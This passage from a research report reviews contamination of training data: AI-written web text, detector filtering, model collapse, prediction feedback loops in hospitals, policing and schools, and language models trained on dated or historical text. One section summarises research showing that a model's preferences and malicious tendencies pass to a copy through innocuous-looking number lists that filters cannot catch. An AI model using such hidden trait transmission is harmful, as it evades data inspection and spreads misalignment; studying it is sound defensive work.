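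Estimates of the AI share of new pages agree more closely, and two made by different methods are both 35%. Pew's 35% covers only the small minority of pages with a date, which may not be typical. Graphite's higher figure covers only articles and listicles, and has been level since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues, however, find that the AI share of the whole web has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Both findings can be right, because the whole web also includes shops, local businesses and old pages that someone has since rewritten. None of these figures is near the 90% that Europol, in a 2022 report, expected by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

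The share of pages containing AI text also varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues estimate it at 29.5% for .com pages and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. It is 11.6% among the few hundred sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% among the least connected sites. Pages without any English seem cleaner, at 17%, but this is the least certain of their figures, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI text in a multilingual test and more than half of the non-English pages are in languages that none of the tests included.

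### What a filter lets through

Suppose half of all new text is AI-written and a developer removes everything that a detector flags. If the detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly rejects 1% of human text, then out of every 100 documents 2.5 AI documents and 49.5 human ones remain, and 2.5 out of 52 is 4.8%. In general, with a for the AI share before filtering,

AI share after filtering = a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

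In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 4.8% is 480 billion tokens of machine text, more than the 300 billion on which GPT-3 trained. The 95% figure is generous, and the error rates that Visokay and colleagues report give higher figures for machine text.

| Detector | AI text it catches | Human text it rejects | AI share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 95% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Pangram 4, English | about 87% | almost none | 11% |
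| Open Pangram, English | 72.5% | 4.5% | 22% |
| Open Pangram, other languages | 36% | 1% | 39% |

The 87% is calculated from how often Pangram 4 missed the AI texts that Open Pangram caught on an English benchmark, and how often it missed those that Open Pangram also missed. Much of the AI text in these tests came from 2023 models, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

Adding a second detector helps only partly, because detectors tend to miss the same texts. Open Pangram and another program, Binoculars, each missed about 28% of the AI text on that benchmark. If their misses were unrelated, 8% would escape both, but the correlation that Visokay and colleagues measured implies about 13%. Benchmark results also may not carry over to the web, since Visokay and colleagues estimate from their model that Binoculars performs close to chance on real pages.

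Filtering also becomes less effective as AI text makes up more of the web. If 90% of new text were AI-written, 31% of what the hypothetical detector let through would be AI text. The AI text that passes is the text that most resembles human writing.

Choosing cleaner sources may do more than improving the detector. Without a filter, government pages have an AI share of about 6%, nearly as low as that of the evenly mixed web after the hypothetical filter. Filtering government pages too would lower their share to about 0.3%. But a model trained on official documents learns little about how most people write.

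### When bias grows and when it settles

Some contamination of new text is therefore unavoidable, and the damage depends on how training uses that text. Taori and Hashimoto study a loop in which people produce m new examples each round, the latest model adds k more, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. They track a bias, such as how often a program labels the people in photos as nurses.

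Suppose each model's outputs have the same bias as its training data, give or take an error δ. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias of every later model stays within

(m + k)/m × δ

of the bias in human data, no matter how many rounds follow. With equal amounts of human and machine data the limit is 2δ, and with nine machine examples for every human one it is 10δ. A steady supply of human text therefore keeps the loop stable, provided that training adds little bias of its own.

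Whether a model's outputs worsen a bias in the data depends partly on how the model chooses them. In one example, nobody can tell from a photo whether a health worker is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A program that always picks the likelier label will label every new photo "nurse". If people and the program label equal numbers of photos, the share of nurses in the data climbs from 67% towards 83%. A program that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%.

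Their experiments fit this pattern. Gender bias in an image-labelling task grew markedly under feedback. Toxicity and repetition increased when language models trained on their own output, but much less when the models sampled their words than when they searched for the most probable continuation.

### Model collapse

Rare things may also disappear when models learn from other models' output. Burden and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 1% of people wear red hats. A random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance of containing no red hats. If a model learns only from a sample without red hats, its output will not include any, and a second model trained only on that output will not produce any either. Averaged over many samples, the share of red hats stays at 1%, because a few samples contain too many. But once the share in a model's training data reaches zero, it cannot recover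 unless somebody adds human data again.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained a series of copies, each on the output of the model before it. Later models made more errors and eventually produced repetitive nonsense. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round's training data.

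Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web joins the old text rather than replacing it. In their experiments with language models and image generators, replacing the data made each generation worse, whereas accumulating it avoided collapse. They also proved this for the simple case of linear regression. If each model's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the latest batch is only 1/i of the total in round i, and its random errors add 1/i² times the original expected squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its original size.

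This result depends on the errors being random, because random errors in different batches partly cancel, while a consistent slant does not. Taori and Hashimoto's more exact formula covers the case where people add no new data after the original human text. If each round adds as much machine text as there was human text at the start, the bound is δ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 3δ after 10 rounds and 5δ after 100. Keeping the old data thus protects a model better against noise than against a slant that every generation shares.

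By 2026, researchers still disagreed about how much this matters in practice. In a position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions. Dolezal and colleagues think the amount of AI text now online makes collapse an empirical concern. They leave open whether a model has to train on its own output to collapse, or whether output from many different models has the same effect. Visokay and colleagues say the consequences depend on how developers weight web text in training. A sudden collapse looks unlikely for any developer who keeps the old archives, and a gradual loss of variety is more plausible.

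There is some evidence of that loss on the web. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages resembled one another in meaning 33% more than human pages did, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. In months with more AI text, the whole sample was also more similar in meaning and more positive, but monthly correlations cannot rule out other causes. They found no significant link with factual errors or with uniformity of style, although most of the Americans they surveyed expected both.

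### Traits that no reader could find

Filters can look for AI authorship or for undesirable content, such as insults or bad advice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that the second kind of filter can fail completely. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, discarding any answer that contained anything else. Then they trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from about 12% before the training.

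Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that earlier training had made malicious, the copy began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions, even though the experimenters had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. No particular list contained the trait, so inspecting the lists more closely would not have helped.

The effect largely vanished when the two models came from different base models, the general networks that developers later adapt. Cloud and colleagues show mathematically that if two models start from the same parameters, a small enough step of training the second on the first one's output moves the second towards the first, whatever the output is about. A model that starts from different parameters has no such connection to the first.

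This condition makes the finding less worrying for text gathered from the open web, where most machine writing comes from models unrelated to the one in training. It also gives developers another reason to train a model like the Scientist AI from scratch. The risk is greatest for a company that adapts one base model repeatedly and trains each version on text written by the previous one. Such a company has to know which model wrote the text, because it cannot make the data safe by reading it. A detector of AI authorship is the right kind of tool here, but it misses the shares of AI text given in the table above.

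### People who write like models

Even text written by a person, which this report has so far counted as clean, may show AI influence, because people read a great deal of AI text and may pick up its habits. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) analysed hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a model helped to write, but a later version of the paper also found the change in conversational podcasts, where scripts are less likely.

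Written text shows a similar change. Bestvater and colleagues measured how often a list of typical AI words appeared in web pages published after ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026, and em dashes became about twice as common. The cause is harder to establish here because the counts include both pages that models wrote and pages by people who have started to write like models.

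The evidence concerns vocabulary, and people who say "delve" more often have not necessarily changed their views. But it weakens two tests for clean text. A recording of a live conversation proves that a person spoke, but it no longer proves that the person's language is independent of AI. Detectors may also become less accurate as people adopt the patterns that detectors look for. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms mainly on pages from before 2022, so they had to assume how much the rate might have changed since.

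Of the three tests, only a capture date before 2022 excludes this indirect influence, but it also excludes all newer text. Hospitals can create new records free of AI influence by withholding an AI system's score for some patients. Nobody can do the same for language, because writers who never used a chatbot would still read and talk to people who use one.

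## How much untouched signal remains in records of decisions

A capture date before 2022 is good evidence that no chatbot influenced a text. Many files on patients, defendants and borrowers predate any model, so AI cannot have affected them. But these files reflect what doctors, judges and banks decided, and those decisions often changed what happened next.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One method produced rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

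Asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk when deciding whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept their death rate low.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model fitted to the records learns the 5% but cannot learn the 25%, because doctors sent almost no asthmatic patients home.

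The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still chose logistic regression to use on patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they had no way to find other mistakes of the same kind. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively.

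Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, and the researchers suspect this was because patients with either condition received earlier or more aggressive care. Gaps in the records also reflected doctors' judgement. Patients without a result for one common blood test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors rarely ordered the test for people who looked healthy.

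An expert can delete the asthma term from a readable model or replace it with a positive one. But the new value has to come from medical knowledge because the records do not contain it, and an expert can correct only the patterns that look wrong.

Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on how people use the model. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. Only a hospital deciding whom to treat needs the repaired version. The old records correctly show what happened to asthmatic patients under usual care, which included intensive care, but not what would have happened without it.

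### Outcomes that nobody saw

The pneumonia files contain an outcome for every patient, but court files often lack outcomes for some defendants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with bail. A defendant released on bail may fail to appear for trial or commit another crime, which are the outcomes that court risk scores are supposed to predict. A defendant who stays in jail can do neither, so the file contains no evidence of what that person would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects banks, which learn about repayment only from people to whom they lent money.

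Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of the 700 fail to appear. If the judges had released everyone, between 70 and 370 would have failed to appear, since any number of the 300 in jail might have done so. The failure rate with everyone released is therefore between 7% and 37%, and ten times as many records would leave that range just as wide. Statisticians call this partial identification.

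An analyst could get a single number by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files, but a judge may have noticed something in court that nobody wrote down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) stresses that such hidden factors can affect both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single answer only under the assumptions that the recorded facts account for who got released and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even without hidden factors. For instance, if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, that kind has no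 outcomes to reweight.

When judges disagree, the records include outcomes for some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. If courts assign cases more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants, of whom 117 fail to appear, the range of possible failure rates for the whole group narrows to between 11.7% and 21.7%. Two well-known studies of bail used differences in leniency, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). If all of a court's judges followed the same strict rule, later researchers would have less to learn from.

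The gap also makes it harder to test a new system. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) points out that the test data come from the decisions the system is meant to improve.

### Hospital models that spoil one another's records

Once hospitals act on a model's predictions, the model changes the records. Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 real intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the use of such models and its effects on patients. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three scenarios.

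| What the hospital does | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney model, then builds a new model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm. The researchers measured it with the alarm set to catch 90% of the patients who die. If 900 of 1,000 patients survive, each drop of ten percentage points in specificity means 90 more false alarms.

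In the second scenario, the new model did not influence the records it is trained on, but they are still misleading. *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, published by Mount Sinai, the lead researcher's institution, explains that preventing one complication can also prevent the death that would have followed. The new model is therefore trained on records of patients who showed signs of danger but survived because an earlier model had warned their doctors. Liley and colleagues faced a similar problem when they rebuilt Scotland's admission score.

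The third scenario involves no retraining. When doctors act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other model's prediction goes out of date. Mount Sinai says that hospitals should then base predictions on freshly gathered data, which can be costly or impractical.

Simulations like these depend on assumptions about how often staff follow a prediction and how well their treatment works. The study is good evidence that these ways of using models can do harm, but a particular hospital cannot use it to estimate how much harm to expect. Vaid recommends that health systems start recording which patients a prediction has influenced.

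Retraining can work well when nobody has acted on the model's predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a model trained on records from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. In simulated use on patients from 2018 to 2023, its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months gave almost the same result as every six. The models in the two studies predict different things, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of contamination, but the contrast fits Vaid's explanation.

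### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Checking whether a model still predicts well can fail to reveal contamination, as a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues shows. A medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and they no longer get radiotherapy. These patients needed it most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

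The numbers below are invented. The centre has 100 patients of each kind and used to treat all of them.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, everyone treated | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Alive after six months, only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the model now appears better at predicting survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after people start using it. They prove that a model is always self-fulfilling when the treatment helps every kind of patient and the hospital gives it only to those with a good outlook.

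The reverse can also happen. In the ward of 100 patients described earlier, using the score kept 12 people from deteriorating, and the score's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.66. The meaning of a change in AUC depends on which patients the hospital treated before and which it treats now.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
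| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The table holds only when the model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, but their numerical experiments show that harmful models can pass the check without extreme treatment effects.

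Another common check is calibration, which tests whether 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of an outcome have it. This check would catch the radiotherapy model, because only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But it would also flag the ward score, whose predictions failed because treatment worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. So if a hospital's model still matches its new records perfectly, the records are clean because the model has not helped any patients.

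This makes it harder to interpret the poor results of some models already in use. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a low AUC in such a test can mean either that a model predicts badly or that it has helped people. Suppose a model catches 50 of 100 patients who are heading for sepsis, and its alerts prevent 25 of those cases. The records will then contain 75 cases, 50 of them missed, so this model will also appear to have missed two thirds. The Epic model may have helped patients in this way or may simply predict badly, and the accuracy figures alone cannot settle which.

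Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The group without access would also serve as a holdout. None of these recent hospital studies measures how much a deployed model has altered its own future training data, so the evidence for contamination in medicine still comes mainly from simulations and theory.

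### Patrols, recommendations and school dropouts

Police find more crime where they look for it. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analyse a system that sends patrols to the areas where its records show the most crime. Their results come from a mathematical model and simulations, not from observations of a police force.

Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, and one patrol in ten finds a crime in either. A department that sends 600 patrols to the first area and 400 to the second will record 60 crimes and 40, which appears to justify the 60/40 split. If instead 12% of patrols find a crime in the first area and 10% in the second, the same patrols record 72 crimes and 40, and the first area's share of the records rises to 64%. If the department then assigns patrols in proportion to those records, the share rises again. Ensign and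 colleagues prove that under their model even a small difference in crime eventually sends nearly every patrol to one area.

Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the records by discarding more of the crimes found in heavily patrolled areas. If the department keeps each crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the other area, it keeps about 29 of the 72 and 24 of the 40, which restores the true ratio of 12 to 10. The method works only if the department knows where it sent its patrols. Crimes reported by residents depend less on patrols, but Ensign and colleagues find that adding them weakens the feedback without removing it.

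*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates users who only partly know what they will like and who choose items with the help of a recommender that learns from their choices. Similar users ended up choosing more of the same things than they would have with an ideal recommender, and were no happier as a result. The losses were also larger for some users than for others. The researchers could measure these effects because they had set the users' true preferences themselves. A real service has only the choices, which would look much the same if people's tastes were naturally alike.

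The education study observes a deployed system, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each student's risk of not graduating so that schools can help those at high risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses school warnings of this kind as an example of a prediction meant to change the outcome, because a school that warns about a student hopes that the student will graduate after all.

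Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of Wisconsin's data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The state's warning system accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. To test whether it helped them, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cutoffs for its risk categories. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that they had no effect. The later records are therefore probably close to what they would have been without the system, at least for students near the cutoffs.

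### Changing the world and learning from it

The Wisconsin system seems to have changed little and left its records fairly clean, whereas the simulated hospital models changed a lot and spoiled theirs. Rodemann and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. They ask how well a model can describe the original population if it learns from a sample of people who have reacted to its predictions. In simplified form, their limit on its extra error, compared with the best available model, is

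extra error ≤ terms that shrink as n grows + C × (m/n)^(1/p) × (aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1)

n is the number of people in the sample, m is the largest number of people whose data change in any one round, and k is the number of rounds. The number a measures how strongly the data and the model respond to each other, and C and p are constants.

A bigger sample reduces the first part of the limit, but it doesn't reduce the second part if the same share of people react, because m/n stays the same. The effect of repeated retraining depends on a. After ten rounds, the last factor is about 2 if a is 0.5 and about 113 if a is 1.5. A system that provokes strong reactions can therefore lose any useful guarantee within a few updates.

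Rodemann and colleagues find that a developer who doesn't know how people will react gets the best guarantee from the original model, and that each round of retraining on altered data weakens the guarantee for the retrained model. Retraining doesn't improve the model, but the altered data show how many people react, which can improve the guarantee. Suppose a route-planning app has 1,000 test users, and 30, 20, 25 and 25 of them change their data in four successive rounds. If the developer uses only the round with the most changes, the formula puts the share of all users who will react at no more than 3.9%, with 95% confidence. Using all four rounds lowers the limit to 2.9%. Rodemann and colleagues therefore advise keeping the first model and using the later data to estimate how far the population will shift once everyone has the app.

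German labour market records from 1975 to 2017 illustrate the theory. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. If the training works, the people with the worst predictions find jobs sooner. In a group of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, the records of 1,816, or 3%, had changed within 14 days. The formula guarantees, with 95% probability, that a retrained model's error on the original population exceeds its training error by at most 0.3. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this and people's reactions for 0.29. The guarantee is loose, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a total error of only 0.69 on the same scale.

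A second exercise used 41,585 people and simulated the training. The researchers assigned between 1% and 50% of the group to courses and assumed that everyone who took a course found work. The guarantee weakened as they assigned more people.

Rodemann and colleagues call all this an illustration, because a proper application would need a record of past predictions, which job centres rarely have. It also describes the worst case, because the formula allows for people reacting in ways that nobody understands. A job centre that knows who took a course can do better. If it also chose some of those people at random, it would change many lives and still learn a good deal about the baseline from everyone it did not choose. Organisations that change outcomes without keeping track of what they did face the trade-off, but careful ones can avoid much of it.

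### What keeps a baseline in the records

How far a system moves an average outcome depends on three quantities:

change in the recorded rate = share flagged × share of those who get help because of it × effect of the help

Suppose a school system flags 10% of students, half of them get extra help as a result, and the help raises their chance of graduating by 10 percentage points. The overall graduation rate rises by half a point, and the rate among flagged students rises by 5 points. If a hospital flags 40% of its patients, treats them all and lowers their risk by 30 points, the recorded rate falls by 12 points. Of the two, only the school's records would still serve as a rough baseline.

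| Field | Evidence | What could preserve a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Real admissions, simulated use of models | A log of influenced patients, or caregivers without the model |
| Policing | Mathematical model and simulation | A log of patrols, and to some extent crimes that residents report |
| Recommendation | Simulation | A log of what the service showed, and visits without recommendations |
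| School dropout | Deployed system | Weak effects, and scores kept on file |
| Job training | Real records, partly simulated training | Job centres that do not yet use the model |

When a model's predictions have only weak effects, a baseline survives without any planning. But nobody would choose weak effects in medicine, where predictions are meant to change what happens, so hospitals have to rely on the other safeguards. A log is the easiest of these, but if the model influenced the care of every high-risk patient, a log cannot show how those patients would have fared without it.

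A staggered rollout, like the Welsh trial of a score for emergency admissions, supplies untouched records until the last place joins. Rodemann and colleagues imagine the German employment service testing a model in some job centres before introducing it everywhere. Until then, the remaining centres produce untouched records from the same years as the test, which helps to separate the model's effects from those of a recession. The comparison is more convincing if the service picks the first centres at random than if it starts with Bavaria, where the labour market may differ from the rest of the country.

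Groups that never use the system can provide a baseline for longer. But they usually have a reason for staying out, and the system may still affect them. A hospital that cannot afford a risk score may have poorer patients and fewer staff than one that can. A job-seeker who gets training at a centre that uses the model may take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone at a centre without it.

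## Whether old records can answer present questions

If nobody keeps a group outside the AI system, the last records it did not influence date from before it was introduced, and they get older every year. A hospital in this position can use old records, which describe slightly different circumstances, or new ones, which its own risk score has influenced. The better choice depends on how quickly circumstances change and how strongly the score affects the records.

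Suppose the hospital wants to know the average baseline outcome for its current patients, on some scale of recovery. If it averages n records, its expected squared error is

mean squared error = σ²/n + bias²

where σ is the spread of outcomes among individual patients and the bias is how far the records are off on average. Adding records shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second. The invented figures below set σ at 1 and assume that the true average drifts by 0.02 a year and that contamination has shifted the recent records by 0.06.

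| Records | Number | σ²/n | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, five years old | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.0101 |
| Recent, contaminated | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.06 | 0.0036 |
| Recent holdout | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The contaminated records give a smaller error than the old ones, and the holdout's is far smaller than either. Even a holdout of 278 patients would have a smaller error than the million contaminated records.

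The old records would do better than the contaminated ones if they were less than about three years old, if drift were slower than about 0.012 a year, or if the contamination bias were above 0.1. The bias can easily be that large. In the ward of 100 patients described earlier, the score cut the recorded rate of deterioration from 30% to 18%, a bias of about 0.26 on this scale. Ten thousand untouched records from such a ward would do better than the contaminated ones for about 13 years.

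These figures also assume that the average drifts in the same direction every year. If it is as likely to fall as to rise each year, the changes partly cancel, and the expected error of the five-year-old records is only 0.0021. Old records would then have a lower expected error than the contaminated records until they were nearly nine years old.

A hospital that can hold out only 100 patients does best to combine their records with its contaminated ones. Giving the holdout a weight of 26% results in an error of 0.0026, compared with 0.01 for the holdout alone. But choosing the weight requires a rough idea of the contamination bias, which the hospital can measure only to within about 0.1 using 100 patients.

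### Language models that stop at a date

A language model answers thousands of different questions, so no single number describes how outdated its training text is. Researchers can still study the effect of outdated text by training models only on text from before a chosen date. Economists have begun to do this to avoid lookahead bias. For example, a test of whether a model could have predicted share prices from the news of 2015 is misleading if the model was trained on text about 2016.

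Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of web text in date order, and saved a version at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They say that avoiding lookahead bias reduces performance very little, which seems to understate the loss. On seven standard tests, the 2024 version averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, a model of the same size with no date limit, and 58.5% for the much smaller Gemma-3-1B. The 2024 version came close to Gemma-3-4B on questions about everyday physical tasks but scored 54.4% on easy science questions, where Gemma-3-4B scored 81.8%.

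The date limit probably explains little of this gap. LLaMA-7B, released in 2023 and so trained on older text, averaged 66.1%. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. In their test on financial news, portfolios built with the dated models performed nearly as well as those built with models that had seen later text. For a developer who wants text free of chatbot output, the useful versions are those dated 2021 or earlier.

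Smaller dated models take fairly little computing to train. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, which took around 2,000 hours on one high-end processor or the equivalent. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), the dated model ChronoBERT did better on every language-understanding task than StoriesLM, which was trained on news articles up to 1963. ChronoBERT's newer design may account for part of the difference.

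### Models from 1913 and 1930

Much earlier cutoffs show more clearly what old text lacks. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a twin, with the same design and amount of computation, on modern web text. Talkie was close to its twin at understanding language and handling numbers, but did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap. The researchers suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain some of the rest.

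In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost all from books in Harvard Library. They compared it with other historical models on science questions and asked the models about events from 1700 to 2025. An answer counted as recall if it gave correct information that was not in the question, even if the year was wrong.

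| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Easy science questions | Recall of events before the cutoff | Recall of events after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 34% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
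| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would get about 25% of the science questions right. Talkie needed eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, a modern model from 2019, to do slightly better. Most models trained on old text also do poorly on questions about their own times, so old text is a limited source even for old questions.

Some of the deficit comes from how the questions are worded. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Scores on questions in modern wording may therefore underestimate a historical model's understanding of present situations.

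A model trained on old text can also learn a little about something new from examples in its prompt. Levine and colleagues showed Talkie several programs in Python, a language about sixty years newer than its training text, and gave it 100 attempts at each problem in a new set. It solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, it turned a program for encoding a cipher into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models trained on the web did far better.

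The drift that Talkie faces was uneven. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and calculated how improbable each was according to the model. The average improbability rose after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

They expected to release a larger model in the summer of 2026 and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even if they succeed, the model will have no information about the last hundred years unless someone supplies it.

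### Later text that gets past the cutoff

Keeping later text out is harder than choosing a cutoff date. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. According to Levine and colleagues, this can happen when a modern document carries the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series that began before 1913. The library catalogue gave the year the series started, so later volumes passed the filter.

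Transcribing old books by machine also introduces errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription programs make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

Tests for leaks can miss them. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a test that asked dated models who won American presidential elections. None of the versions shown named the right winner of an election after its cutoff, but one with a 1999 cutoff answered "Obama" for 2020. The test found no leak because the answer was wrong, but a model without later text would be unlikely to produce that name unless the prompt contained it. Leaked attitudes are even harder to find. Luo and colleagues warn that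 TypewriterLM may have absorbed social values from after 1913 that their tests cannot detect.

AI influence can also return when developers teach a historical model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge Talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to its period. After this kind of training, an earlier version answered in numbered lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only training answers whose words came from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of common words such as "the". However, a modern model still wrote some of the questions and helped to choose the answers.

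Asking a modern model to imitate the past is no substitute for old records. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that models told to write as if they lived in 1914 did not produce convincing text. Disclaimers about being unfamiliar with something "as of 1914", and others like them, spoiled up to 20% of some models' attempts. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 avoided later ideas but wrote less fluently.

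### What users would want without a recommender

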